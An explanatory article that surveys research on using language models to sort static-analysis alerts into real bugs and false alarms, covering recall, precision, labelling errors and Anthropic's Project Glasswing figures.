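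One way to reduce false alarms is to improve the scanner. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026) presents refined CodeQL rules that removed 409 of 500 reviewed false alarms and still flagged 7 of 8 real flaws, though eight flaws are too few to give a useful miss rate.

The alternative is to have a model read each alert and the relevant code and decide whether the reported error can really happen. Calling an alert a false alarm is a narrower claim than calling the code safe, since it concerns one error at one place, but it must still hold for every possible execution. Recall here is only the share of real alerts that the model keeps, so flaws that the scanner never reported don't count.

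### Tencent's 433 alerts

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies alerts from BkCheck, a scanner that Tencent built and runs on every code change. A developer reviews each alert, and a second reviewer checks any the developer considers false. Five employees told the researchers that each review takes about 10 minutes, so an alert takes 10 to 20 minutes of human time.

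The dataset has 433 alerts from September 2024 to June 2025. Reviewers had judged 328 of them false and 105 real. The alerts cover null pointer use, division by zero, and array access out of bounds. The researchers dropped alerts with missing code and those the reviewers couldn't settle. Including the dropped alerts, more than 90% of the scanner's alerts were false, compared with 76% in the dataset.

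They tested four models, running each three times per alert and taking the majority verdict. Four of the six methods were ordinary prompts, some with worked examples or descriptions of the bug type. The other two combined a model with static analysis. LLM4SA gives the model the alert and a lot of surrounding code, while LLM4PFA checks whether the path to the error is possible. The table shows recall and, in parentheses, the number of real bugs each method would have hidden.

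| Method | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek-R1 | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.66 (36) | 0.83 (18) | 0.62 (40) | 0.84 (17) | 26–52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 (25) | 0.94 (6) | 0.79 (22) | 0.90 (10) | 24–40% |
| Worked examples | 0.64 (38) | 0.74 (27) | 0.59 (43) | 0.83 (18) | 43–72% |
| Bug-type descriptions | 0.54 (48) | 0.87 (14) | 0.64 (38) | 0.83 (18) | 52–65% |
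| LLM4SA | 0.84 (17) | 0.72 (29) | 0.65 (37) | 0.86 (15) | 84–96% |
| LLM4PFA | 0.75 (26) | 0.88 (13) | 0.79 (22) | 0.86 (15) | 94–98% |

The best method in the paper removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, but it would also have hidden 13 to 26 of the 105 real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, it would have saved about 100 hours of review, at 20 minutes per false alarm, and hidden 13 real bugs. With GPT-4o, it removed roughly 13 more false alarms and hid 13 more real bugs, which looks like a bad trade.

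The share of false alarms removed means little without recall. LineVul, an older neural network in the same study, labeled every alert a false alarm. It removed 100% of the false alarms but also dismissed all 105 real bugs. Its accuracy was still 76%, higher than that of any prompt-only LLM method.

Du and colleagues say that companies expect at least 90% recall. Only step-by-step prompts with Claude and DeepSeek reached that level, but they removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. Du and colleagues conclude that people still need to review some alerts, but a model could replace at least one of the two rounds of review. For each alert, the model costs at most $0.12 and takes under two minutes.

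Replacing one round of human review with the model seems reasonable, because a person would still look at every dismissal. The risk would then depend on how often the person and the model overlook the same bug. The study can't measure that, because it treats the reviewers' final decision as correct.

### How LLM4PFA rules out a path

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*, introduced LLM4PFA and tested it on open-source software. It starts with the place where a problem could arise, the place where it would cause an error, and the chain of function calls between them. It then works through the functions in order:

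1. It finds the conditions that decide whether the program gets to the next point in the chain. Some must be true for the program to reach it, and others must be false so that the program doesn't leave early.
2. A language model works out which values the variables in those conditions can have, assuming the problem has occurred (for example, that the pointer is null). If a condition depends on another function, the model can fetch and read its code.
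3. The model translates the conditions and value ranges into formulas for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once.
4. If they can't, the path is impossible and LLM4PFA dismisses the alert. Otherwise it carries the constraints into the next function. If it reaches the end without a contradiction, it keeps the alert.

In one false alarm, CodeQL warned that the Linux kernel might use a null pointer called `tun_info`. The kernel sets two other variables to true only if `tun_info` isn't null, and it uses the pointer only if both are true. The pointer therefore can't be null at the line in the alert, and Z3 can prove this once it has the right formulas.

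Z3 checks only the formulas it is given. If the model leaves out a possible value or the extraction step picks the wrong conditions, Z3 may correctly find a contradiction in the formulas even though the real program can crash. In the open-source test, LLM4PFA missed 3 of 45 real bugs, at least one because it had extracted the conditions incorrectly. A simplified version of the method kept the alert for that bug, but only because it failed to solve the constraints.

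VulnSAGE checks more of the model's work. The model has to cite the program facts behind its interpretation, such as which object a function initializes, and conventional program analysis checks them. If the support is missing, the verdict is "uncertain". On 187 labelled reports, VulnSAGE rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. When Chen and colleagues turned the check off, missed defects rose from 1 to 3 on one set of reports, and accepted false alarms rose from 4 to 14 on another. The model still interprets the confirmed facts, so VulnSAGE's dismissals aren't proofs either.

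### Asking the model several times

In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tried to catch a model's mistakes by running it several times on the same alert. Their consistency check compares the verdicts from these runs. Their second technique, LLM reasoning evaluation, shows the model the reasoning from each run and asks it to choose a verdict.

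Three mid-tier reasoning models from OpenAI (o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) reached at least 98% recall and at least 94.8% specificity on three collections of test programs (Juliet, FormAI and SV-COMP). A consistency check was enough to reach these figures on Juliet and SV-COMP, while the FormAI result also used a second technique.

Running a model several times helps catch random mistakes, but not mistakes it repeats in every run. Suppose a model wrongly dismisses 10% of real bugs in a single run, and a team dismisses an alert only if three runs all call it false. If the misses are random and independent for each bug, the team will lose only 0.1% of the bugs. If the model wrongly dismisses the same 10% every time, the team will still lose 10%, despite three matching verdicts on each. Requiring agreement also means the team dismisses fewer false alarms. A model that recognizes each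 false alarm 95% of the time will do so in all three runs only about 86% of the time, if the runs are independent.

Other results suggest that many mistakes repeat. LLM4PFA hid at least 13 of Tencent's real bugs despite a majority vote over three runs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) found that neither majority voting nor debate between models improved results in most tests.

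Misleading information in the prompt is one source of repeated mistakes. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with notes from a static analyser, some of which the researchers had made up. False notes saying a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes saying a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it.

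This asymmetry is bad for a tool whose job is to dismiss alerts, and asking again with the same false note probably won't help much. Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help either. Checking each note against the code in a separate call and showing the model which notes were wrong worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

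### When the model has seen the test

Juliet is a public collection of small programs with deliberately planted flaws. A model's training data may include these programs and their answers, so a high score could come from memorization. That memorization wouldn't help the model assess a company's private code that wasn't in its training data.

Klieber and colleagues tested whether o4-mini was reciting remembered verdicts by removing identifying details from Juliet cases, but the model could often still identify the cases. A further "flipped-verdict" experiment suggested that it was reasoning about the code and not just recalling a verdict, though they say this doesn't definitively rule out overfitting.

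They therefore base their general claims mainly on FormAI, which they scored against their own unpublished labels. A model could have been trained on the FormAI programs, but it couldn't have memorized those labels. This is a good precaution, but it makes the results depend on a small group of people whose labels outsiders can't inspect.

Another option is to use code that is too new to be in the training data. Xiong and Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4 on alerts from five C and C++ projects with vulnerabilities fixed between January and March 2026, at least ten months after the model's training cutoff. Working through the coding tool SWE-agent, the model recognized 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 1 of 28 real flaws. So memorization can't fully explain good results.

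Deshapriya and colleagues also labelled four datasets that the models hadn't seen. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, to measure how well the models identified false alarms. The highest score ranged from 0.52 on one dataset to 0.96 on another, and they recommend that teams test models on their own code instead of trusting public benchmarks.

### Programs that trigger the flaw

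Klieber and colleagues also had the model write a small program that triggers the reported flaw, as evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning or anyone's label.

The trigger has to be valid, because a program can cause a crash by doing something the real software would never do. Klieber and colleagues used a validity check that rejected every trigger the model had written for a false alarm, so a trigger that passed was strong evidence of a real flaw.

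Triggers can also correct human labels, because an alert that reviewers called false is real if a valid trigger makes the flaw happen. But the lack of a trigger is only weak evidence that an alert is false, since writing one can be hard even for a real flaw. VulnSAGE kept 85 of the 90 real defects in its test, but the researchers could reproduce a flaw by running the code for only 25 of its positive verdicts. A team that dismissed every alert without a trigger would miss many real bugs.

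Triggers are still useful for deciding what to report. VulnSAGE processed 45,440 alerts on popular open-source projects and reproduced 104 defects. Maintainers had responded to 26 of these and confirmed 24.

### How far the results carry over

The Tencent figures come from a fairly small number of real bugs. LLM4PFA with Claude kept 92 of 105 real bugs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 80% to 93%. The intervals for individual bug types are wider. The dataset has only 19 real divide-by-zero bugs, so even for a method that caught all of them, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 15%.

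The results also depend on the type of alert and the code it involves. Most methods did best on divide-by-zero alerts and worst on null-pointer alerts. The alerts that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements. Du and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the limits of Tencent's scanner, since most of its alerts involve short pieces of code. A scanner that follows data through many functions would give the judge harder cases, and models have missed a much larger share of the real bugs among Android kernel warnings.

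The same model and tools can perform very differently on another codebase. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent wrongly dismissed 1 of 28 real flaws in the recent C and C++ projects, but 5 of 19 in a sample of alerts from real Java projects. In the same Java sample, GPT-5 with a tool called OpenHands removed 93.3% of the false alarms but also dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws. These samples are small, but a team that knew only the 93.3% figure could make a serious mistake.

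A model's rank on one dataset also doesn't predict its rank on another. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly the best model on a public Java benchmark, with an F1 score of 0.910, but scored only 0.372 on alerts from real projects. Most of the models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may well miss fewer bugs, but a company would still need to test a new model on its own alerts.

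### Could the reviewers have discarded real bugs?

Every recall figure from Tencent depends on the 328 alerts labelled false really being false. Du and colleagues call it "highly unlikely" that reviewers discarded real bugs, given the company's "security-first" principle and its two rounds of review. They also rechecked the labels and found no errors.

Two rounds of review are better than one, but the second reviewer could see the first one's verdict and the reason for it, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could mislead both. The paper doesn't report how often the second reviewer overruled the first, which would have given some idea of the error rate. Code also has to pass BkCheck, so a busy developer has some incentive to call an alert false.

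Even a few labeling errors would matter. Suppose 16 of the 328 "false" alerts, or about 5%, were real bugs, so that the dataset had 121 real bugs instead of 105. If LLM4PFA with Claude had dismissed 15 of those 16, its recall would fall from 88% to 77%. If it had flagged all 16, its recall would rise to 89%, but the study would have counted those 16 correct verdicts as mistakes.

A quick way to look for such errors is to reread the alerts that the model flagged and the reviewers dismissed. For LLM4PFA there are only about 6 to 19 of these, depending on the model. Klieber and colleagues describe a few cases in which the model's verdict differed from their own label and, after reading its explanation, they concluded that the label was wrong.

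But rereading only the disagreements can make the model look better than it is, because it misses any bug that both the model and the reviewers dismissed. To estimate the number of such bugs at Tencent, someone would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the roughly 300 alerts that both dismissed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Even if 59 sampled alerts turned out to have no bugs, there could still be a dozen or so bugs among the 300.

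## Android kernel warnings: when a model dismisses a real bug

A model and human reviewers can both dismiss a real bug. Li and colleagues describe such a bug from an audio driver in Android's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They use it to introduce EVIDENT, a system in which a language model helps investigate a scanner's warnings but never decides to discard one.

The driver copies a list of settings from a user's program into an array with 16 places. The program also supplies a count, and the driver stops if the count is above 16. A scanner warned that the copying could still run past the end of the array. The warning looks wrong to anyone reading only those few lines, because the driver checks the count against the right limit just before copying.

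The check can be bypassed because the count arrives as a 64-bit integer, which can be negative. After the check, the driver stores the count in a 32-bit integer, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits. The value −4,294,967,279, or −(2^32 − 17), is below 16, so it passes the check. Its lowest 32 bits are the number 17, so the driver writes past the end of the array. The vendor's fix, Ahire's *asoc*, makes the driver reject negative counts too.

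Li and Pei noticed models making this kind of mistake when they built BugLens, an earlier system that lets the model decide (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, 2025). The models called code safe because it contained a check, without working out whether the check was effective. Code with a check usually is safe, but the presence of a check is a poor reason to dismiss a warning. One of their examples is a function that limits a number to the size of an array, but only when a certain configuration setting is on.

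### Leaving the decision to an analyser

EVIDENT uses Eva, a tool in the Frama-C platform for analysing C programs, to make the final decision. Eva calculates, for each variable at each point in a program, a set containing every value the variable could have there, rather than running the program on one input at a time. Frama-C's *Eva, an Evolved Value Analysis* demonstrates this with a function that returns the absolute value of an integer. Eva raises an alarm at the line that negates the number, because the smallest 32-bit integer has no positive counterpart.

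The sets can be larger than necessary, so Eva also raises false alarms. But Frama-C describes the analysis as sound, meaning that it reports every possible error of the kinds it supports. Dismissing a warning requires an argument that covers every execution, which a sound analysis provides and a model's explanation doesn't.

EVIDENT has a language model write a harness, a small C program that sets up the objects the driver needs and then calls the relevant part of the real driver code. Eva analyses the result. The harness is needed because a precise analysis of the whole Linux kernel is impractical. Analysing only the suspicious line doesn't work well, because it loses the limits that earlier code places on the values.

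The model can make the same mistake in the harness that it would have made in a verdict. For the audio driver, it might set the count to a number between 0 and 16, which is reasonable for normal use. Eva would correctly find no overflow in that harness, and the phone would still have the bug. EVIDENT therefore makes the model give each numeric input the full range of its C type, so the count starts as any 64-bit integer. It then runs three checks on the harness:

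1. **Input range.** Does each input still have its full range when the driver code starts? In one harness, the model had set up an index correctly but then added a line that returned early if the index was too large. That removed exactly the values the warning was about.
2. **Sink reachability.** Does Eva get as far as the operation in the warning? One harness contained an object with the wrong layout, which caused an error earlier on. Eva never analysed the operation, so the lack of an alarm there meant nothing.
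3. **Path reachability.** Does the harness skip a step that the scanner reported between the input and the operation? One harness left out a function that the driver was supposed to call, and the driver took a fallback route to the same operation.

If a check fails, the model gets the reason and can revise the harness. Each warning ends with one of three outcomes:

- **Not a bug:** the harness passed every check, and Eva ruled out the reported error. Only this outcome removes the warning.
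- **Still a bug:** the harness passed, but Eva couldn't rule out the error. Despite the name, this doesn't confirm that the bug is real.
- **Unresolved:** the model couldn't produce an acceptable harness, or Eva gave no usable result, for example because it ran out of time.

Most failures therefore take up some of a reviewer's time but don't hide a bug. With GPT-5.5, for example, EVIDENT kept 57 false alarms after a completed analysis and left one unresolved. This often happened because Eva wasn't precise enough or the harness used simplified stand-ins for other kernel functions.

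### Results on 200 warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 126 from a research scanner called Suture and 74 from a CodeQL query. According to the reference labels, which were based on earlier papers and further manual checks, 40 warnings were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. The researchers ran each method three times per warning and took the majority outcome.

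The researchers compared EVIDENT with BugLens and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the full kernel source. They also tested a second version of Codex, which they told to prioritize avoiding missed bugs and to keep a warning when unsure. The table counts unresolved and uncertain warnings as kept.

| Model | Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) | Correct (of 200) | Accuracy |
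|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 142 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 153 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 146 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 152 | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 138 | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 153 | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 134 | 67.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 155 | 77.5% |
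| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 118 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 64 | 32.0% |

EVIDENT removed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the 40 real bugs. With GPT-5.5, reviewers would have 98 warnings left to read, about half the original number, including the 40 real bugs. Each warning took about ten minutes to check and cost about $0.50.

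Codex dismissed 18 real bugs even though it could move between files and work over several turns, so lack of access to the code doesn't explain its misses. Xiong and Zhang found that these two abilities were the main reason agents filtered alerts better than single prompts.

Telling Codex to be careful was worthwhile, since it kept seven real bugs from being dismissed and added only one false alarm. The careful version was uncertain about just four warnings, all of which were real bugs. It dismissed another 11 real bugs without expressing enough doubt to keep them, so a policy of escalating uncertain cases to a human wouldn't have caught those.

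### Higher accuracy and more missed bugs

With GPT-5.5, all three methods that let the model decide were more accurate than EVIDENT, by 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points. They also missed 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs, while EVIDENT missed none. The arithmetic for BugLens shows how both can be true:

- EVIDENT is right about 102 false alarms and 40 real bugs, or 142 warnings.
- BugLens is right about 127 false alarms and 26 real bugs, or 153 warnings.

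BugLens correctly judges 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT but gets 14 more real bugs wrong, for a net gain of 11 correct verdicts out of 200, or 5.5 percentage points. EVIDENT's 58 mistakes are all false alarms that somebody still has to read. BugLens makes 47 mistakes, but 14 of those are real bugs it dismissed, which nobody will look at again.

Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, but few security teams would consider them equally bad. Tencent's employees reported spending up to 20 minutes on each false alarm. At that rate, removing 25 more false alarms saves about eight hours. Kernel warnings may take longer to review, but hiding 14 kernel bugs would still be a serious drawback. By simple counting, EVIDENT is better than BugLens if one missed bug is worse than two unnecessary reviews.

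The comparison also depends on the share of warnings that are real, which was 20% in this test. If it were 5%, and each method still removed the same shares of false alarms and real bugs, BugLens would be 79% accurate and EVIDENT 66%. If half the warnings were real, EVIDENT would be 82% accurate and BugLens 72%. BugLens therefore looks best on accuracy when real bugs are rare, as they normally are among scanner warnings.

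The share of dismissals that are wrong is the more useful figure for deciding whether to trust them. BugLens with GPT-5.5 dismissed 141 warnings, and about one in ten of those was a real bug. For the standard version of Codex, about one in eight dismissed warnings was a real bug.

In the table, EVIDENT was both safer and more accurate only with GPT-5.4 mini. One false alarm shows why. A driver limited a count to 18 before filling two 18-element arrays. With BugLens, the model identified the need to compare the limit with the array size, but it never did so and kept the warning. With EVIDENT, the model only had to write the harness, and Eva compared the numbers.

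### Which restrictions prevented the misses

Li and colleagues changed parts of EVIDENT to see which ones mattered, using GPT-5.5 each time.

| Version | False alarms removed | Real bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs have their full range, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| Full range and checks, model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| Full EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

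The rule about input ranges made the biggest difference. In eight of the nine misses without it, the model chose too narrow a range, as in the audio driver example.

The checks prevented only one further miss, so this experiment is weak evidence that they help. They may matter more with weaker models. The three other models left a total of six real bugs unresolved, each time because the harness failed a check and the model couldn't repair it. Without the checks, Eva would have analysed those faulty harnesses and might have missed some of the bugs.

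The third row shows the risk of having a model do a final check on the results of a good analyser. The model had Eva's output and access to the kernel source, but it removed fewer false alarms than Eva alone and dismissed four real bugs. In three cases, it made a mistake about how C handles integers. In the fourth, it dismissed Eva's alarm because it classed the operation itself as safe.

### How much forty bugs can show

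Finding no misses among 40 bugs is a good result, but the zero-failure bound for 40 cases still allows a miss rate of about 7%, or one real bug in 14. All four models worked on the same bugs, so their results don't count as 160 independent trials.

The bugs may not be independent either. Suture found 39 of the 40, all in the sound and I2C modules (I2C is a connection between chips). If the 40 warnings came from only 15 separate programming mistakes, the bound would be 18%. Li and colleagues also developed the three checks on the same 200 warnings. It helps that they used harnesses from a different model and finalized the checks before the main evaluation, but they couldn't have learned from these warnings to check for a type of harness error that the warnings don't trigger.

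A tool that keeps every real bug in one test can still miss some in another. In Li and Pei's test, BugLens cut Suture's false alarms from 227 to 9 and kept all 24 real bugs. In the later comparison, it missed between 4 and 17 of 40 real bugs. That comparison used different models and a different set of bugs, and Li and colleagues had turned off the stage that checks whether an error has security consequences.

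In the original test, BugLens had already missed real bugs with some models. Li and Pei used OpenAI's o3-mini as their main model because it did best on the task. On a set of 120 warnings with 22 real bugs, BugLens missed none with o3-mini, 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even o3-mini missed some bugs in single runs, but the majority vote corrected those misses.

Li and Pei read the warnings that BugLens flagged and found four real bugs that Suture's reviewers had dismissed, so the labels contained errors too. As at Tencent, rereading only the flagged warnings can't reveal bugs that both the model and the reviewers dismissed. Some could remain among the 160 warnings labeled false alarms in the EVIDENT test, so the reported zero means only that EVIDENT removed no known bug.

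EVIDENT's result of zero misses is still more convincing than BugLens's was. It held for all four models, and few misses are likely because the model can't dismiss a warning by itself.

Eva's guarantee covers only the harness, and the checks look only for certain mistakes in it. A dismissal therefore doesn't prove that the real driver is free of the bug, because the harness may leave out an execution that triggers it. For example, the input check doesn't cover more complicated relations between values, and the path check tests whether Eva can reach each reported point, but not whether a single execution goes through them in order. The stand-ins for kernel functions could also be wrong. According to Frama-C, Eva can analyse only sequential code, so a dismissal doesn't rule out an error that needs two threads running at once. A proof about a whole program, such as the seL4 kernel, doesn't depend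 on a harness in this way.

People can inspect EVIDENT's dismissals because it saves the harness, the check results and Eva's output. Anyone can rerun the checks and Eva. A reviewer who suspects that the model has restricted an input can look for the line that does it.

### Assurances receive less scrutiny than alarms

A check in the code can mislead a model, and so can a tool's note that there is a check. Liu and Gao measured the effect of such notes in their October 2026 experiment. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair a vulnerable version and its patched version, using eleven model configurations from four vendors. They compared false analyser notes with true ones about the same operations, so the presence of a note couldn't explain the difference in results.

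False assurances that a check was present cut detection by up to 19 points and significantly hurt five of the eleven configurations on the main set of functions. False alarms about a missing check did not significantly lower accuracy for any configuration.

The models' written answers suggest why. During audits, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances. So the model could usually recognize a false assurance but often didn't dispute one during an audit. Liu and Gao's explanation is that the model searches for the check after reading an alarm but stops searching after reading an assurance. Their data fit this but don't prove it, and they tested only one model on the separate claims.

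Extra scrutiny of alarms has a drawback. In the same test, deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the *true* notes about something the function didn't guarantee. A judge with this tendency would be good at removing false alarms but would also remove real ones.

Accuracy was a misleading measure for some models that seemed immune to false assurances. Alibaba's qwen-plus called 77% of the functions vulnerable even with true notes, so there were few verdicts for an assurance to change. On 300 new pairs, though, false assurances lowered its accuracy by 11 points. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note shifted verdicts toward what the note claimed. In seven models they hadn't used before, the shift was on average 16 points larger for assurances than for alarms (95% confidence interval 10 to 24 points). The exception was kimi-k2.6, which also flagged most functions and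 whose verdicts shifted little with either kind of note.

Rewording the prompt may not solve the problem. When Liu and Gao presented each assurance as a claim to verify, deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%, but they had picked that wording as the best of four on the same functions. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance.

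Giving the model the results of a separate check on each note worked better on the 300 new pairs, where the hypothesis was fixed in advance. It raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true, but the model still missed a third of the vulnerable functions. For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 percentage points when the notes were true, but neither change was statistically significant.

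The models judged short functions without seeing the rest of the project, mostly with extended reasoning turned off. Agents that can explore a codebase may behave differently. On the other hand, a model could refute every false assurance in the experiment by reading the function, whereas a real analyser's mistakes may be harder to spot.

A full set of true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points in the two configurations where Liu and Gao tested it. For models like these, an analyser's assurances add little even when they are right, and wrong ones can do considerable harm, so a team should verify them before showing them to a judge.

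## Anthropic's Project Glasswing: human review of reported flaws at scale

The Tencent and Android tests covered a few hundred alerts each. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had outside security firms check more than 6,000 of its models' findings in widely used open-source software. This checking covers only verdicts that something is a flaw.

Project Glasswing began in April 2026. Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for a general release, so it let selected companies and open-source developers use it first to secure their own software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers. Most of the published figures come from these scans.

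### From a finding to a published fix

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model searches a project. The outside firms and the maintainers get involved at the end.

1. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5.
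2. Starting with the highest ranks, a separate copy of the model concentrates on each file. It has the source code and a running copy of the program, so it can test its ideas.
3. It reports that there is no bug, or it describes one and supplies a working exploit and the steps to reproduce it.
4. Another copy of the model reads the report and decides whether the bug is "real and interesting". This removes valid bugs that hardly matter.
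5. One of six security firms reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers.
6. The maintainers decide whether to fix it and whether to publish an advisory. Anthropic publishes the details later, normally after 90 days or about 45 days after a fix.

Anthropic skips step 5 for many findings and sends them straight to the maintainers, some of whom have asked for unchecked findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were validating every report before it went out. They warned that Anthropic might have to relax this rule, and promised to announce any change. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its 1,596 reports without outside review.

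### The counts from April to November

In the April figures, human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they had checked, and were within one level of it in 98%.

By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6%), but only 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). So 165 weren't real, and another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

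The table covers findings of every severity. The later figures come from a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updates every month or two, and the earlier ones from Anthropic and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
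| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

More than 90% of the alerts from Tencent's scanner were false, so a tool whose reviewed findings are more than 90% real is a big improvement. Some outside experience supports the figure. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and that the internet company Cloudflare considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans of two of its projects as specific and well reasoned. But *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, from the security company Tenable, calls the findings noisy and says they needed heavy validation.

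### A precision figure from a selected sample

Anthropic calls the 94.2% a "true positive rate", a term that normally means recall, but the figure is actually precision.

The precision figure also comes from a selected group. In May, the model had rated about 92% of the reviewed findings high or critical, compared with only 27% of all candidates. Reviewers had seen roughly 150 of the 16,800 candidates with lower ratings. Echo, a software security company, cautioned in an analysis reported by Help Net Security that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate might only apply to the best candidates.

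By November, 31,590 candidates had not been through outside review. If none of them were real, precision over all candidates would be 16%, and if all of them were, it would be 99%. Neither extreme is plausible, but using the 94.2% to narrow the range requires an assumption about how the firms' cases were chosen. In May, Anthropic projected that it would end up with nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, even if the model found nothing more. It got this number by multiplying 6,202 by 62.4%, which assumes that unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate as checked ones. This assumption is safer within one severity group than across all candidates, but it is still untested.

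Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the true-positive figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attack would require access that the project assumes attackers don't have. The figure is a reasonable measure of whether the model reads code correctly, but a poor estimate of how many new flaws worth fixing the model has found.

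None of these figures can be used to estimate recall, because this is another case of partial verification. Before any person is involved, the search can miss a flaw because its file ranked too low to scan, the model reported no bug in the file, or the second copy of the model rejected a correct report. Anthropic has not published a check of any of these decisions.

### How severe the confirmed flaws are

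The November dashboard compares the model's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The ratings match exactly for 88.0% of them, almost the same share as in April.

| Model's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Most of the agreement comes from the large number of "high" ratings. Rating every finding "high" would have matched the firms' ratings 65% of the time. Agreement was lowest for the model's most severe rating, "critical", where the firms agreed with 170 of 302 ratings (56%).

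The table is also hard to reconcile with the May results. In the table, 96% of the findings that the model had rated high or critical kept one of those two ratings, compared with only 69% of the real ones in May. The model or the firms' standards may have changed, but selection is a more likely explanation. The table covers only reviewed findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes the severe ones. If a firm downgrades a finding to "low", Anthropic has less reason to report it, and the disagreement may never appear in the table. The 88.0% is therefore probably too high for reviewed findings in general.

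Maintainers rate the flaws lower still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Echo examined 27 flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The model had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments.

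One of the other seven was in Temporal, a system for running long business processes. The model described an attacker who could control other customers' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Anthropic's general explanation for such differences is that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see. A team could give the model those rules. Without them, a team that follows the model's ranking will spend time on problems that could have waited.

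### Crashes and logic flaws

Mythos Preview's early findings were mostly memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of an array or using memory after the program has released it. Carlini and colleagues focused on these errors partly because they are particularly easy to verify.

The usual tool is AddressSanitizer, which checks the program's memory accesses, stops the program when one is invalid, and prints the location. A reviewer runs the reported input and sees whether this happens, without having to trust the model's explanation. Anthropic had earlier used this approach with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and reported 112 Firefox bugs to Mozilla, all of which were real.

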